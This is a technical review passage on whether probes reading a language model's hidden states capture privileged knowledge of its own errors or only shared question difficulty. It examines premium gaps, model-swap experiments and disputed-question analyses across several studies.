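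The same happened on average across TriviaQA questions, and shorter articles raised P(IK) more, presumably because the answer was easier to find in them. Kadavath and colleagues also added hints to mathematics problems. Hints that led to the right answer gave a higher P(IK) than hints that led to a wrong one. Hints from a different problem lowered P(IK), so extra text doesn't always raise it.

P(IK) can't depend only on the question's intrinsic difficulty, which was the same with and without the article. But this isn't evidence that it tracks stored knowledge, because the answer is in the prompt. Another model would also find the rodeo question easier with the article in front of it, and an external probe's score could rise for the same reason. Testing for stored knowledge requires keeping the whole prompt the same and changing the model.

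### From subjects to single facts

KEEN can estimate how much a model can recall about Napoleon, but not whether it can recall which military academy he attended. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych, 2025) trained probes on single facts about football players, films, cities and songs. A typical prompt was "The city of birth for the player Youri Djorkaeff is", and the probe's input was the hidden state at the last token. Testing single facts matters because Gemma 2 2B could recall some but not all of the tested facts for 1,865 of the 3,669 subjects. The probe separated the facts the model could recall from those it could not with an AUROC of 0.896 and an accuracy of 82.0%, compared with a baseline accuracy of 50.9%.

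Tamoyan and colleagues took several precautions against shortcuts. Some of their earlier prompts ended in different words for different relations, which the probe could exploit, so they rewrote all the prompts to end in "is". They balanced known and forgotten facts across the relations in each category. They also trained probes on the smaller model Pythia 1.4B before it had been trained, and these probes were no more accurate than the baseline.

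These controls leave much public information in place. Gemma knew 67% of the facts about films but 31% of those about players. The published counts imply that a predictor given only the category would be right 65% of the time and have an AUROC of 0.67. The test on the untrained model doesn't rule out shared difficulty either, because an untrained model has not learned which subjects are famous. Accuracy is also a poor measure for that test. Even after training, the probe on Pythia 1.4B was only 2.8 percentage points more accurate than the baseline, although its AUROC was 0.842.

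The labels also make the task easier. Tamoyan and colleagues counted a fact as known if more of the answer's tokens were among the model's 500 most likely predictions than among the least likely 30% of the vocabulary, and as forgotten in the opposite case. They left out facts in between, so the probe never has to classify borderline cases. Because they did not grade the models' answers, a "known" fact can be one that the model gets wrong. They did not compare the probe with a measure of popularity or with another model's hidden states.

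*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) did compare its probes with popularity, measured by page views. The study collected 791,060 mostly obscure facts from Arabic Wikipedia and asked about each in Arabic and English, eight times per language. A fact counted as known if at least three quarters of the valid answers were correct. Probes on the hidden state before the answer separated known facts from those the model never got right, with an AUROC of 0.953 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.923 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.890 for Gemma-4-31B. Page views alone reached at most 0.60, and question length at most 0.58. Uneven page views don't distort AUROC as they do the correlations in KEEN's comparison.

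Aijaz and colleagues also compared which facts different models knew. They used Jaccard similarity, the number of facts in both models' sets divided by the number in at least one. For models from different families, it was 0.75 to 0.91 for unknown facts but only 0.16 to 0.61 for known ones. If models A and B each know 10% of the facts and their known sets have a similarity of 0.3, A knows 46% of the facts that B knows and 6% of those that B doesn't. Predicting whether B knows a fact from whether A does would then give an AUROC of only 0.70, so a signal specific to B could improve the prediction considerably.

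The evidence from Aijaz and colleagues doesn't show that the probes found a signal specific to the target model. The sets of facts that different models knew overlapped 5 to 12 times as much as chance would produce. One model's hidden states could also predict another model's knowledge better than the first model's record of right and wrong answers does, because they may distinguish a fact it narrowly missed from one it had never encountered. Aijaz and colleagues tested probes only on the target model's own hidden states. They left out partly known facts, and none of their controls removes the effect of the subject area.

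### Teaching a model facts that nobody else knows

Invented facts offer a way to separate stored knowledge from fame. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, used them in a study of self-reports, without probes. They put each question to a model and, in a separate prompt, asked whether it knew the answer. They then calculated

*d*′ = Φ⁻¹(*H*) − Φ⁻¹(*F*),

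where *H* is the share of yes replies for questions the model answered correctly, *F* is the share for those it got wrong, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If the replies are unrelated to correctness, *d*′ is 0, however often the model says yes.

Park and colleagues developed a training method to raise this score. It repeatedly makes 32 randomly altered copies of a model, scores each copy on its answers and self-reports, and shifts the model's parameters towards the better copies. After training on TriviaQA, the *d*′ of Qwen2.5 1.5B rose from 0.20 to 0.93, while its accuracy hardly changed. Its *d*′ also rose on three other trivia datasets, which Park and colleagues take as evidence that the model had not simply learned which TriviaQA topics it was good at. Shared difficulty could also explain these results. The formula corrects for saying yes too often, but a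 model that says yes to easy questions and no to hard ones will still get a high *d*′ on any dataset.

Their experiment with FictionalQA, a set of questions about invented events, controls for question difficulty much better. They taught Qwen2.5 1.5B the answers to half of the questions, which raised its accuracy on the whole set from 1.5% to 51.6%. They then trained the model's self-reports on TriviaQA alone, and *d*′ on FictionalQA rose from 0.20 to 0.65. If the underlying confidence is normally distributed with equal spread for right and wrong answers, AUROC rose from about 0.56 to 0.68.

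The events are fictional, so real-world fame can't explain the result. If the two halves are otherwise alike, the main difference is what this particular model was taught. This is the best evidence in this section for a signal that depends on one model's knowledge. But the model had seen the taught questions during training, so it may answer yes because a question is familiar, without retrieving the answer. Park and colleagues also didn't check how well a model without this teaching would have predicted the results.

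### Predictions for the tests that follow

The two views predict different results when researchers change the model, compare models or look at single facts.

| Test | If probes detect stored knowledge | If probes detect only difficulty and topic |
|---|---|---|
| Self-probe against external probes, all questions | Self-probe ahead, perhaps only slightly | Model with the most informative hidden states ahead, whichever model is the target |
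| Same comparison on the disagreement subset | Self-probe clearly ahead | No consistent advantage for the self-probe |
| Training facts into the model | Frozen probe's scores rise for taught facts but not for similar untaught ones | No such difference |
| Removing facts from the model | Frozen probe's scores fall for the removed facts | Scores stay about the same |
| Known and unknown facts about one subject | Known facts score higher, even if equally difficult | Equal scores for equally difficult facts |

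Ashuach and colleagues call the self-probe's advantage over the best external probe the premium gap. They argue that if the private part of the hidden state carries no information about correctness, probes on external models that represent the question better should beat the self-probe. A self-probe that beats every external probe would be evidence for privileged knowledge. Agreement between the models could hide such a gap on the full set of questions.

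The predictions about changing the model depend on the change leaving the frozen probe's direction intact. Gottesman and Geva tried an early version of the training test by fine-tuning LLaMA2 7B on articles about particular subjects. If a method for removing a fact only stops the model from stating it, and the model still retrieves it, a probe that detects retrieval should keep giving a high score.

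The test in the last row distinguishes knowing a fact from recognising its subject. A probe that detects only familiar names could pass the training and removal tests if training or removal changed how familiar the names were. But it would give the same score to two equally difficult facts about Napoleon even if the model knew only one of them.

The recall mechanism also suggests that privileged knowledge should be easier to find for trivia than for mathematics. A model can retrieve a birthplace while it processes the question, but it usually has to work out a long calculation as it writes, so there may be much less for a probe to detect beforehand.

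## Does a model's own hidden state predict its errors better than another model's?

One way to look for privileged knowledge is to keep a target model's record of right and wrong answers and change whose hidden states the probe reads. Researchers grade the target's answers once. They then give the same questions to several source models, record each source's hidden states, and train one probe per source to predict the target's results. In the notation of Ashuach and colleagues, the prediction for a question *q* is

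*ŷ* = *f*(*h*(*q*; *M*_source)),

where *f* is the probe. For a self-probe, the source is the target itself.

The external probes in this design also train on the target's results, so they can learn that the target is weak in history even though their inputs are another model's hidden states. Learning the target's strong and weak topics therefore gives the self-probe no automatic advantage. If the self-probe still predicts errors better, the target's hidden states may contain information about its errors that the other models' states lack, or they may just represent topics and difficulty more clearly. Distinguishing these explanations is the main problem in interpreting such experiments.

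### Why each source needs its own probe

A probe trained on one model's hidden states usually can't be applied to another's. A hidden state has 4,096 entries in Llama-3.1-8B and 3,584 in Qwen2.5-7B, so the weights for one don't fit the other. Gemma-2-9B also has 3,584 entries, but there is no reason to expect each one to mean the same as the corresponding entry in Qwen. If we rotated every hidden state *h* in a model by a matrix *R* and adjusted the rest of its parameters to match, the model would give the same answers. But a probe with weights *w* would then need the weights *Rw* instead, because (*Rw*) · (*Rh*) = *w* · *h*. Two separately trained models will almost certainly end up with different coordinates, so a probe trained on one would fail on the other even if both encoded the same information.

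Fine-tuned versions of one model can be an exception, since fine-tuning often changes the hidden-state coordinates only a little. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026), probes for how fine-tuned models assess themselves were trained on one model's hidden states and worked well on another's, across 30 ordered pairs of models.

### Two models with overlapping training data

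Kadavath and colleagues ran an early version of the swap with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, that had the same architecture. One had trained on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset, and the other on a single copy of it mixed with a larger, lower-quality collection of web text. They fine-tuned one copy of each model to predict A's results on TriviaQA and another copy to predict B's. Fine-tuning changes the whole model, so they were comparing starting points, not fixed hidden states.

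| Starting model | AUROC on A's results | AUROC on B's results |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8633 | 0.8460 |
| B | 0.8631 | 0.8717 |

The two starting points did equally well on A's results, but B did better by 0.026 on B's results. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, showed the same pattern.

One can estimate the own-model advantage by averaging the two scores in which a model predicts itself and subtracting the average of the other two:

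½(0.8633 + 0.8717) − ½(0.8460 + 0.8631) = 0.013.

As in the pairs that Xiao and colleagues tested, averaging cancels any fixed lead that B has as a predictor.

B's average over both columns is also 0.013 higher than A's. The table is therefore consistent with two equal effects, an own-model advantage and a general superiority of B, which cancel on A's results and add up on B's. But B may simply be the better starting point, with a lead that happens to be larger on one set of results. A single poor training run could also explain the table. Three of the four scores lie within 0.009 of one another, and if the fourth had been 0.872 instead of 0.846, the own-model advantage would have been zero. Kadavath and colleagues call the results "mixed but encouraging", but they give only one score per combination, so we can't tell from the table which explanation is right.

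Using such similar models makes it less likely that one of them is a much better source. But models with the same architecture and overlapping training data probably know many of the same facts, which leaves less private knowledge to find.

### Premium gaps on full test sets

Ashuach and colleagues used Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which come from three developers. Each model was a target and a source for the other two. They also used Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a text-embedding model, but only as a source. It is several hundred times larger than the embedding model used in Seo and colleagues' AQE.

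The factual questions came from Mintaka (4,000), TriviaQA (10,000) and HotpotQA (10,000). Ashuach and colleagues left out HotpotQA's supporting documents so that the models had to answer from memory. They trained a linear probe on every fifth layer of each source, tested it in ten parts as described earlier, and averaged the AUROC over the layers. The table shows the resulting premium gaps.

| Target model | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
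|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.017 | +0.018 | +0.021 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.002 | 0.000 | −0.012 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.005 | −0.010 | −0.007 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.014 | −0.010 | −0.006 |

Only Gemma had positive, statistically significant gaps, and no model had a positive gap on mathematics. Gemma's gaps are small. On TriviaQA, the published figures imply a rise from about 0.73 to 0.75. The significance test is also somewhat lenient, because it treats the ten parts as independent even though any two of the ten probes share eight ninths of their training questions.

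The pattern changes little with the type of probe or the choice of layers. With small neural networks instead of linear probes, Gemma's gaps were 0.019 to 0.020, and the other two models' gaps were slightly below zero. When Ashuach and colleagues compared the best layers instead of averaging, Gemma's gap on TriviaQA grew to 0.031, but Llama's gaps were negative on all three datasets.

They included Qwen3-32B because a larger model might represent questions better and so make the external probes stronger, but on these three datasets it did not. The smaller models' gaps stayed the same to three decimal places, so Qwen3-32B's hidden states never beat the best source already in the comparison. Its premium gaps were also negative, which means a much smaller model's hidden states predicted Qwen3-32B's errors slightly better than its own did.

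### Why Gemma is the best source

With linear probes, Gemma's hidden states gave the best predictions in seven of the nine combinations of the three original targets and the three datasets, and with neural networks they did so in all nine. Gemma was the target in three of the nine. In the others where its hidden states did best, they predicted Llama's or Qwen's errors better than those models' own hidden states did.

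Ashuach and colleagues give two possible explanations. Gemma may represent the public features of a question more clearly, such as how obscure its subject is, or its hidden states may also carry private information about whether Gemma knows the answer. Since the models agree on most factual questions, a sign that Gemma will succeed is usually also a sign that Llama will. A probe on Gemma's hidden states could then use Gemma's private information as a stand-in for Llama's, and this could outweigh any advantage of probing Llama's own hidden states.

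Clearer public features don't seem to fully explain Gemma's lead, because we would then expect a similar margin whichever model was the target. On TriviaQA, Gemma's hidden states beat all others by at least 0.018 when Gemma was the target, but were no better than Llama's when Llama was the target. The average of the two models' premium gaps, 0.009, is a lower limit on the own-model advantage for this pair, because the premium gap measures the lead over the best external source, and the lead over any other source is at least as large. Across the three datasets, the published gaps imply lower limits of 0.004 to 0.010 on the own-model advantage when Gemma is paired with Llama or Qwen2.5-7B.

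These figures are similar in size to the 0.013 from Kadavath and colleagues' table and to the 0.005 to 0.013 in the three pairs that Xiao and colleagues tested. Differences on full test sets should be small, as in the worked example with 1,000 questions. The figures are still weak evidence of privileged knowledge, because a source's lead can vary between targets for other reasons. Gemma might be especially good at representing the kinds of question on which its own results vary most. The missing premium gaps for Llama and Qwen are also weak evidence against privileged knowledge, because a model can have a real advantage in predicting its own errors and still predict them less accurately than a source that represents questions better.

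### A larger swap with newer models

Varshney, Surla and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Router*, tested many more combinations. They were building a router, which sends each question to a suitable model, and they wanted it to work for commercial models whose hidden states outsiders can't read. They therefore used hidden states from six open source models to predict whether each of nine target models would answer correctly. The targets were the same six plus Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The 14,469 questions came from MMLU-Pro, the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. From each source they took the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, compressed it to 100 numbers and fitted a logistic regression.

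| Target model | AUROC from its own hidden states | AUROC from the best other source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.826 | 0.886 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.804 | 0.862 |
| Nemotron Nano 30B | 0.750 | 0.883 |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 0.856 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.890 | 0.892 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 0.886 | 0.883 |

Only Qwen3.5 122B had a positive premium gap, of 0.003. It was also the best outside source for all the other targets.

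Since all six open models are both sources and targets, we can calculate the own-model advantage as for Kadavath and colleagues' table. The average AUROC is 0.835 when a model's own hidden states predict its results and 0.838 over the 30 pairs in which the source is another of the six, so the own-model advantage is −0.003, or practically zero. The choice of source matters far more. Averaged over the six targets, AUROC ranges from 0.751 with Nemotron Nano's hidden states to 0.881 with Qwen3.5 122B's.

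This is good evidence that another model's hidden states can replace the target's for routing, but weaker evidence about privileged knowledge of facts. The benchmarks differ greatly in difficulty. Varshney and colleagues' router chose a model that correctly answered 89% of MMLU-Pro's humanities and social science questions, but only 44% of the questions from Humanity's Last Exam. A probe can therefore score well by recognising which benchmark a question comes from. The models also reasoned at length before answering, so much of what decided their success happened after the point where the probe reads the hidden state. Finally, the compression keeps the directions in which hidden states vary most, so it may discard a faint signal about one fact.

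The results for the commercial models show how much public information a text embedding can miss. Qwen3.5 122B's hidden states predicted the results of Claude Opus 4.6 with an AUROC of 0.864 and those of GPT-5.4 with 0.852. The best text-embedding classifiers reached 0.823 and 0.781, respectively. The difference can't come from Claude's or GPT's own hidden states, because no probe had access to them. So when a self-probe beats a text embedding by a few hundredths, its advantage may come entirely from public information.

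### What makes one source better than another

Varshney and colleagues looked for an explanation in the geometry of the hidden states. One of their measures is effective dimensionality,

*d*_eff = (Σ *σ*ᵢ)² / Σ *σ*ᵢ²,

where the *σ*ᵢ are the variances of the hidden states along their principal directions. If the variance is spread equally over *k* directions, *d*_eff is *k*, and if it all lies in one direction, *d*_eff is 1. They also measured how similar the hidden states for different questions are to one another on average. They expected a good source to spread its information over many directions and to keep different questions well apart.

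Their third measure is Fisher separability,

*J* = ‖*μ*₁ − *μ*₀‖² / (tr Σ₁ + tr Σ₀).

Here *μ*₁ and *μ*₀ are the average hidden states for questions the target answered correctly and incorrectly, and the denominator is the total spread within the two groups. *J* was the best guide to which layer of a source to use. But it is calculated from the target's right and wrong answers, so it largely measures how well a linear probe will do and does little to explain why. The first two measures don't use correctness labels, so they could have provided an independent explanation, but the layers where they peaked were not consistently the best ones. It remains unclear why some models are such good sources.

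### Adding hidden states instead of swapping them

A better test would measure how much the target's hidden states add to another model's, rather than comparing the two separately. One could train one probe on the other model's hidden states and a second on both models' hidden states, then measure how much better the second predicts the target's errors. The target's hidden states might be worse predictors overall and still contain useful information that the other model's lack.

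The ordinary swap can miss a private signal in the target's hidden states. Suppose the public information in an external model's hidden states gives an AUROC of 0.80. The target's hidden states represent public information less clearly, so it gives only 0.78, but they also contain a private signal that would give 0.60 by itself. By the formula for combining independent signals, introduced with the AQE, the private signal brings the self-probe to 0.79 and would raise the external probe from 0.80 to 0.81 if added to it. The premium gap is still −0.01, as if the private signal did not exist.

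The test needs a control, because adding almost any second model's hidden states to the probe is likely to improve its predictions. The two models represent public features with different errors, which the probe can average out. The control adds the hidden states of a third model, similar in quality to the target, in place of the target's. If the target's states contain privileged knowledge, adding them would improve predictions more than adding the third model's. When the models swap roles, the new target's states should help more.

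None of the swap experiments above includes this comparison. Varshney and colleagues come closest, because their final router joins the hidden states of several sources and predicts the results of all nine targets at once. Its average AUROC was 0.882, compared with 0.873 for a logistic regression on Qwen3.5 122B's hidden states alone. But the router also uses a neural network and learns from all the targets' results together, so the extra hidden states may account for little of the gain of about 0.008. Varshney and colleagues don't report how much of the gain comes from a target's own hidden states.

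### What a private signal could consist of

*LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, September 2026) suggests what a self-probe might be detecting. The study fine-tuned ten open models, each together with a linear probe, to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions, defined as the probability that the model gave to the correct option. The questions covered general academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic, and whole categories, such as philosophy or ophthalmology, appeared only in the test. After training, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.73 with accuracy, compared with 0.04 for the models' stated confidence before training.

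Yax and colleagues then asked whether the predictions followed accuracy itself or output consistency, which they define as

1 − *H*(*p*) / log *M*,

where *p* is the model's probability distribution over the *M* options and *H* is its entropy, a measure of how spread out it is. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model puts all its probability on one. The two quantities come apart when a model is firmly wrong. If it gives 97% to one wrong option out of four and 1% to each of the others, its accuracy is 0.01 but its consistency is 0.88.

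On medical questions, the predictions of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). It greatly overestimated its accuracy on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, accuracy had the stronger correlation (0.99, compared with 0.84 for consistency). Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the test questions resembled the training questions. The arithmetic categories were very similar, and models trained on arithmetic again tracked consistency when tested on medicine or general subjects. More generally, the further a test question was from the training questions, the closer the prediction was to consistency.

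They call tracking consistency first-person metacognition, because the model uses a property of its own state. They call tracking accuracy near the training questions third-person metacognition, because an outside observer could learn it from the same examples. The latter closely resembles a topic profile. If they are right, self-probes might have an advantage mainly on subjects missing from their training data, where a record of past results helps least. The swap experiments by Kadavath et al. and Ashuach et al. used training and test questions from the same datasets, which favours third-person metacognition.

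Yax and colleagues did not compare models with one another, so their results don't show that the signal is available only in a model's own hidden states. Models tend to be sure of the same easy questions, so Llama's hidden states might predict Qwen's consistency quite well. They did rule out the explanation that the probe just reads the nearly finished answer in the top layer. When they retrained everything with the probe halfway up the network, the average correlation with accuracy fell to 0.55, but the predictions still tracked consistency.

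Even if consistency turns out to be private, it indicates how settled a model's answer is, not whether the answer is true. A probe that reads consistency would give high scores to the model's confident errors, so it could use privileged information and still be useless for finding the model's firmly held false beliefs.

### Predicting behaviour instead of correctness

Models show a much larger own-model advantage when they predict what they would do. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to answer hypothetical questions about their own responses, such as what the second character would be. They then trained other models on the same facts about the target model. On new tasks, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o predicted its own with 49.4% accuracy, compared with 36.6% for Llama. The own-model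 advantage was therefore about 15 percentage points, and more data didn't remove it, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may internally simulate its response and then work out the property it was asked about. In line with this, the models failed at properties of long responses, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. Llama also had no advantage in predicting whether it would change its answer when challenged, reaching 74.5% accuracy against GPT-4o's 76.5%.

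Later studies disagree about how far this extends. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B learned to judge claims about how a model would respond to altered prompts, and each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanation of its answer helped other models predict its behaviour more than explanations from unrelated models did. Correctness is harder to predict than behaviour because it also depends on facts outside the model. Even a model that could simulate its answer perfectly would still need some indication of whether that answer was true.

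## What probes show on questions that models answer differently

Shared difficulty doesn't predict which of two models answered a question correctly when only one did. In the worked example, it gave an AUROC of 0.976 on all 1,000 questions but 0.5 on the 200 that only one model answered correctly.

Factual datasets contain many questions on which models disagree. Ashuach and colleagues found that pairs of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed on an average of 83% of questions in HotpotQA, 80% in TriviaQA and 77% in Mintaka. Depending on the pair, the models disagreed on roughly 1,600 to 2,300 of the 10,000 TriviaQA questions and on 800 to 970 of the 4,000 Mintaka questions.

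Another way to hold difficulty constant is to compare two answers to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports that hidden states recorded during the response still carried a signal in that comparison. A pre-generation probe can't be tested this way because the model computes the same hidden state before both answers, so the nearest substitute is to compare two models on the same question.

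### Two similar models on TriviaQA

Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK) measures more than general difficulty by using questions that only one of two models answered correctly. They fine-tuned the models, A and B, which had overlapping training data, to each predict its own TriviaQA results. The test set had 650 questions that only A answered correctly and 826 that only B did. The table shows the average P(IK) for each group.

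| | Only A is right (650) | Only B is right (826) | Difference in favour of own successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's P(IK) | 0.463 | 0.408 | 0.055 |
| B's P(IK) | 0.409 | 0.477 | 0.068 |

Each model gave higher scores to the questions that only it got right. Chance is unlikely to explain these differences, because the standard error of each would be only about 0.026 even if every score were 0 or 1, the widest possible spread.

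Shared difficulty can't easily explain both differences either. If B's 826 questions are easier for models in general, both models should score them higher than A's 650, which would increase B's difference and reduce A's. If the two scores respond equally to difficulty, these effects cancel in the average of the two differences, which is 0.0615. The effect is slight in the table, where the two models' scores average 0.4425 on B's questions and 0.436 on A's.

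Differences in how the two models score topics don't cancel out, however. Suppose that 65% of the questions only A gets right are about science and 35% are about film, and that these proportions are reversed for B. Suppose also that A's P(IK) is 0.2 higher for science than for film, and B's is 0.2 higher for film than for science. Both differences will then be 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, close to the real figures, even if each model's P(IK) is the same for every question on a given subject. Such topic differences are plausible here because B's training data included a large collection of web text that A's did not.

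The crossed training described in the previous section deals with this problem, because a copy of B trained on A's record can also learn which topics A is good at. Kadavath and colleagues repeated that comparison on the disputed questions alone. They report only that the results were similar to those on the full set, which were mixed.

The signal is also weak. If the scores within each group were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.25, an average difference of 0.0615 would give an AUROC of about 0.57. Kadavath and colleagues describe the difference as small and see room for improvement.

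### Premium gaps on the disagreement subset

Ashuach and colleagues also tested their self-probes and external probes on disputed questions. Each pair of target and source has its own disagreement subset.

If the target is right exactly when the source is wrong, an external probe trained only on disputed questions could look for signs that the source will succeed and predict that the target will fail. It might then do as well as a self-probe, even if the target's hidden states contained privileged knowledge. They therefore trained every probe on both agreed and disputed questions, and left out the agreed ones only when calculating the AUROC.

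The table shows the resulting premium gaps. The first number in each cell is averaged over layers, and the second is for the best layer.

| Target model | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.023 / +0.056 | +0.034 / +0.081 | +0.025 / +0.035 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.032 / +0.065 | +0.018 / +0.030 | +0.020 / +0.042 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.016 / +0.033 | +0.015 / +0.039 | +0.015 / +0.031 |
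| Qwen3-32B | 0.000 / +0.005 | +0.022 / +0.012 | +0.015 / +0.045 |

On questions that models answer differently, all three original models had a clear advantage on all three datasets, whereas only Gemma had one on the full test sets. The nine layer-averaged gaps ranged from 0.015 to 0.034, and all were statistically significant in the main analysis. Small neural networks gave similar gaps, from 0.015 to 0.037. When Ashuach and colleagues added Qwen3-32B to the comparison, the nine gaps kept their size, but two of the three on Mintaka were no longer significant. Qwen3-32B had no advantage on Mintaka. In mathematics, there was no such pattern of advantages.

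These gaps are differences between two poor predictors. Ashuach and colleagues also report each gap as a share of the distance between the best external probe's score and a perfect score, so we can work out the approximate AUROCs. Averaged over layers, they are about 0.50 to 0.57 for the nine self-probes and 0.48 to 0.56 for the best external probes. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the gap of 0.034 is the difference between roughly 0.53 and 0.50. A self-probe that scores 0.53 ranks a random pair of disputed questions correctly only slightly more often than chance.

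Ashuach and colleagues expected low scores because models tend to disagree about questions on which they are uncertain. The labels add to the problem because each model gave only one answer per question, always choosing the most likely next token. When a right and a wrong answer are almost equally likely, a tiny difference decides the label, and even an excellent measure of what the model knows would predict that label badly. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers per question, which gives a finer measure, but they still had to divide the questions into right and wrong to find those that the models answered differently.

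The gap also depends on the layer. It was close to zero or slightly negative in the earliest layers, became reliably positive between about a quarter and two fifths of the way through the model, and grew towards the later layers. Ashuach and colleagues interpret this as the trace of memory retrieval, which builds up as the model processes the question. This fits Geva and colleagues' account of recall. If the self-probe's advantage came only from surface features of the text, we would expect to see it in early layers too.

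### How a gap could appear without privileged knowledge

Testing only on disputed questions may also disadvantage external probes. The following argument is an inference from the worked example, not a finding by Ashuach and colleagues.

In that example, model A correctly answers 600 (86%) of the 700 questions that model B gets right, but only 100 (33%) of the 300 that B gets wrong. B's success is therefore a good sign that A will succeed, so a probe trained on all 1,000 questions can improve its predictions by using any information in B's hidden states about whether B will be right.

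A probe that perfectly predicts whether B answers correctly, and uses no other information, has an AUROC of 0.762 for A on the full set. On the disputed questions, its AUROC is 0 because it ranks every pair in the wrong order. A self-probe that detects only shared difficulty has an AUROC of 0.5 on those questions, so the premium gap is 0.5 even though the self-probe has no privileged knowledge about A.

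Real external probes will be much less extreme, because they mostly use general difficulty. If they measured difficulty perfectly, B's private state might not improve their predictions. But they measure it imperfectly, and whether B knows the answer is further evidence of how hard the question is, so training will tend to give it some positive weight. That weight improves predictions on the full set and worsens them on the disputed questions. If it lowered an external probe's AUROC on the disputed questions to 0.47, there would be a gap of 0.03 even if the self-probe were merely guessing, with an AUROC of 0.50.

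The private information in B's hidden states thus helps an external probe trained on disputed questions and harms one trained on all questions, which biases the comparison in both cases. Swapping A and B does not remove the bias, because A's private information then harms the external probe for B.

The published figures show some signs of this. For Gemma on HotpotQA, the best external probe has an implied AUROC of about 0.48, which is worse than guessing. At the best layer on TriviaQA, Gemma's gap of 0.081 is the difference between AUROCs of about 0.56 and 0.48, so roughly a quarter of it comes from the external probe falling below 0.5. But with about 1,600 to 2,200 disputed questions, an AUROC has a standard error of 0.012 to 0.015, so values of 0.48 could be due to chance.

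Inversion can't explain why several self-probes scored clearly above 0.5, including about 0.57 for Qwen2.5 on both TriviaQA and HotpotQA. Qwen's hidden states therefore contain information that helps identify which disputed questions it will get right. But the best external probes reached about 0.56 in those two cases, so most of that information was also available outside those hidden states, perhaps as Qwen's topic profile. The premium gap measures the remaining 0.015, which a small amount of inversion could produce.

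Both explanations predict a gap that is small in early layers and larger in later ones, so the gap's growth with depth does not distinguish between them. If models retrieve facts as they process a question, B's later layers will contain more information about what B knows. An external probe on those layers could then rely more on B's success and do worse on disputed questions.

Ashuach and colleagues respond to a different objection, that disputed questions are unusually hard and might change the hidden states in a way that favours self-probes. They argue that harder questions should lower all probes' scores equally, whereas the external probes lost more. But the losses were nearly the same. On TriviaQA, Gemma's self-probe fell from about 0.75 to 0.53 and the best external probe from about 0.73 to 0.50, a loss only 0.016 larger. Inversion would also produce a larger loss for external probes,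 so this reply does not rule it out.

### Does the text-embedding model escape the problem?

Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the text-embedding model in the comparison, has no record of right and wrong answers, so it seems to have no correctness signal to invert. The self-probes beat it in all nine cases, by at least the premium gap. This result is stronger evidence for privileged knowledge than the comparison with other language models.

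The embedding model also has weaknesses as a comparison. It doesn't produce answers, so it can't disagree with the target model. The disputed questions must therefore come from some other pair of models, and Ashuach and colleagues don't say which pair they used. The embedding model's developers also built it from a Qwen3 language model, so its vectors may retain some of what that model learned.

Even a pure text classifier can do worse than guessing on disputed questions. Let *p*_A and *p*_B be the two models' chances of answering a particular question correctly, and suppose that their successes are otherwise independent. If exactly one of them is right, the odds that it is A are

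[*p*_A / (1 − *p*_A)] ÷ [*p*_B / (1 − *p*_B)].

Suppose a famous subject multiplies A's odds of success by 3 and B's by 5. A probe trained on A's record will learn to give higher scores to questions about famous subjects. Among the disputed questions, however, fame multiplies the odds that A is the correct model by 3/5, so the probe gives higher scores to questions that A is less likely to have answered correctly. This happens without any information about B's hidden states. The best external probe for Gemma on HotpotQA scored about 0.48, so the embedding model can't have scored higher than that.

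Self-probes can make the same mistake, but a self-probe that is worse at detecting fame would make it less often. Its lead over the embedding model on disputed questions could therefore come from using public information less.

A third language model, C, would allow a better test. The test would compare A's self-probe with an external probe on C's hidden states, using the questions disputed between A and B. C may agree with either model on these questions, so its private information would not systematically lead to the wrong prediction. If A's hidden states still predicted A's results better than C's did, and B's predicted B's results better than C's did, inverted private information could not explain the difference. Ashuach and colleagues' three models would be enough for this test, but they don't report its results. The test would also need to check that the models respond similarly to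 public features such as fame.

### Comparing a model with the average of many others

Researchers can also keep all the questions and remove shared difficulty statistically. Kim and Moon did this for models that answer questions about images in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026). They asked each model what percentage of questions it would get right on each of 11 kinds of task, such as counting objects or reading text. They then tested whether the estimates matched strengths and weaknesses that the model didn't share with others.

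For each model, let *y* be its accuracy on a kind of task, *p* its own estimate, and *R* the average accuracy of the other models. Kim and Moon fitted two straight lines across the 11 kinds:

*y* = *α* + *βR* + *e* and *p* = *α*′ + *β*′*R* + *d*.

The residual *e* is how much better or worse the model does on a question than the other models' results would predict, and *d* is how much higher or lower its estimate is than those results would predict. The partial correlation is the correlation between *e* and *d*. It is zero for an estimate that only follows shared difficulty, and for one that is right only about the model's overall accuracy.

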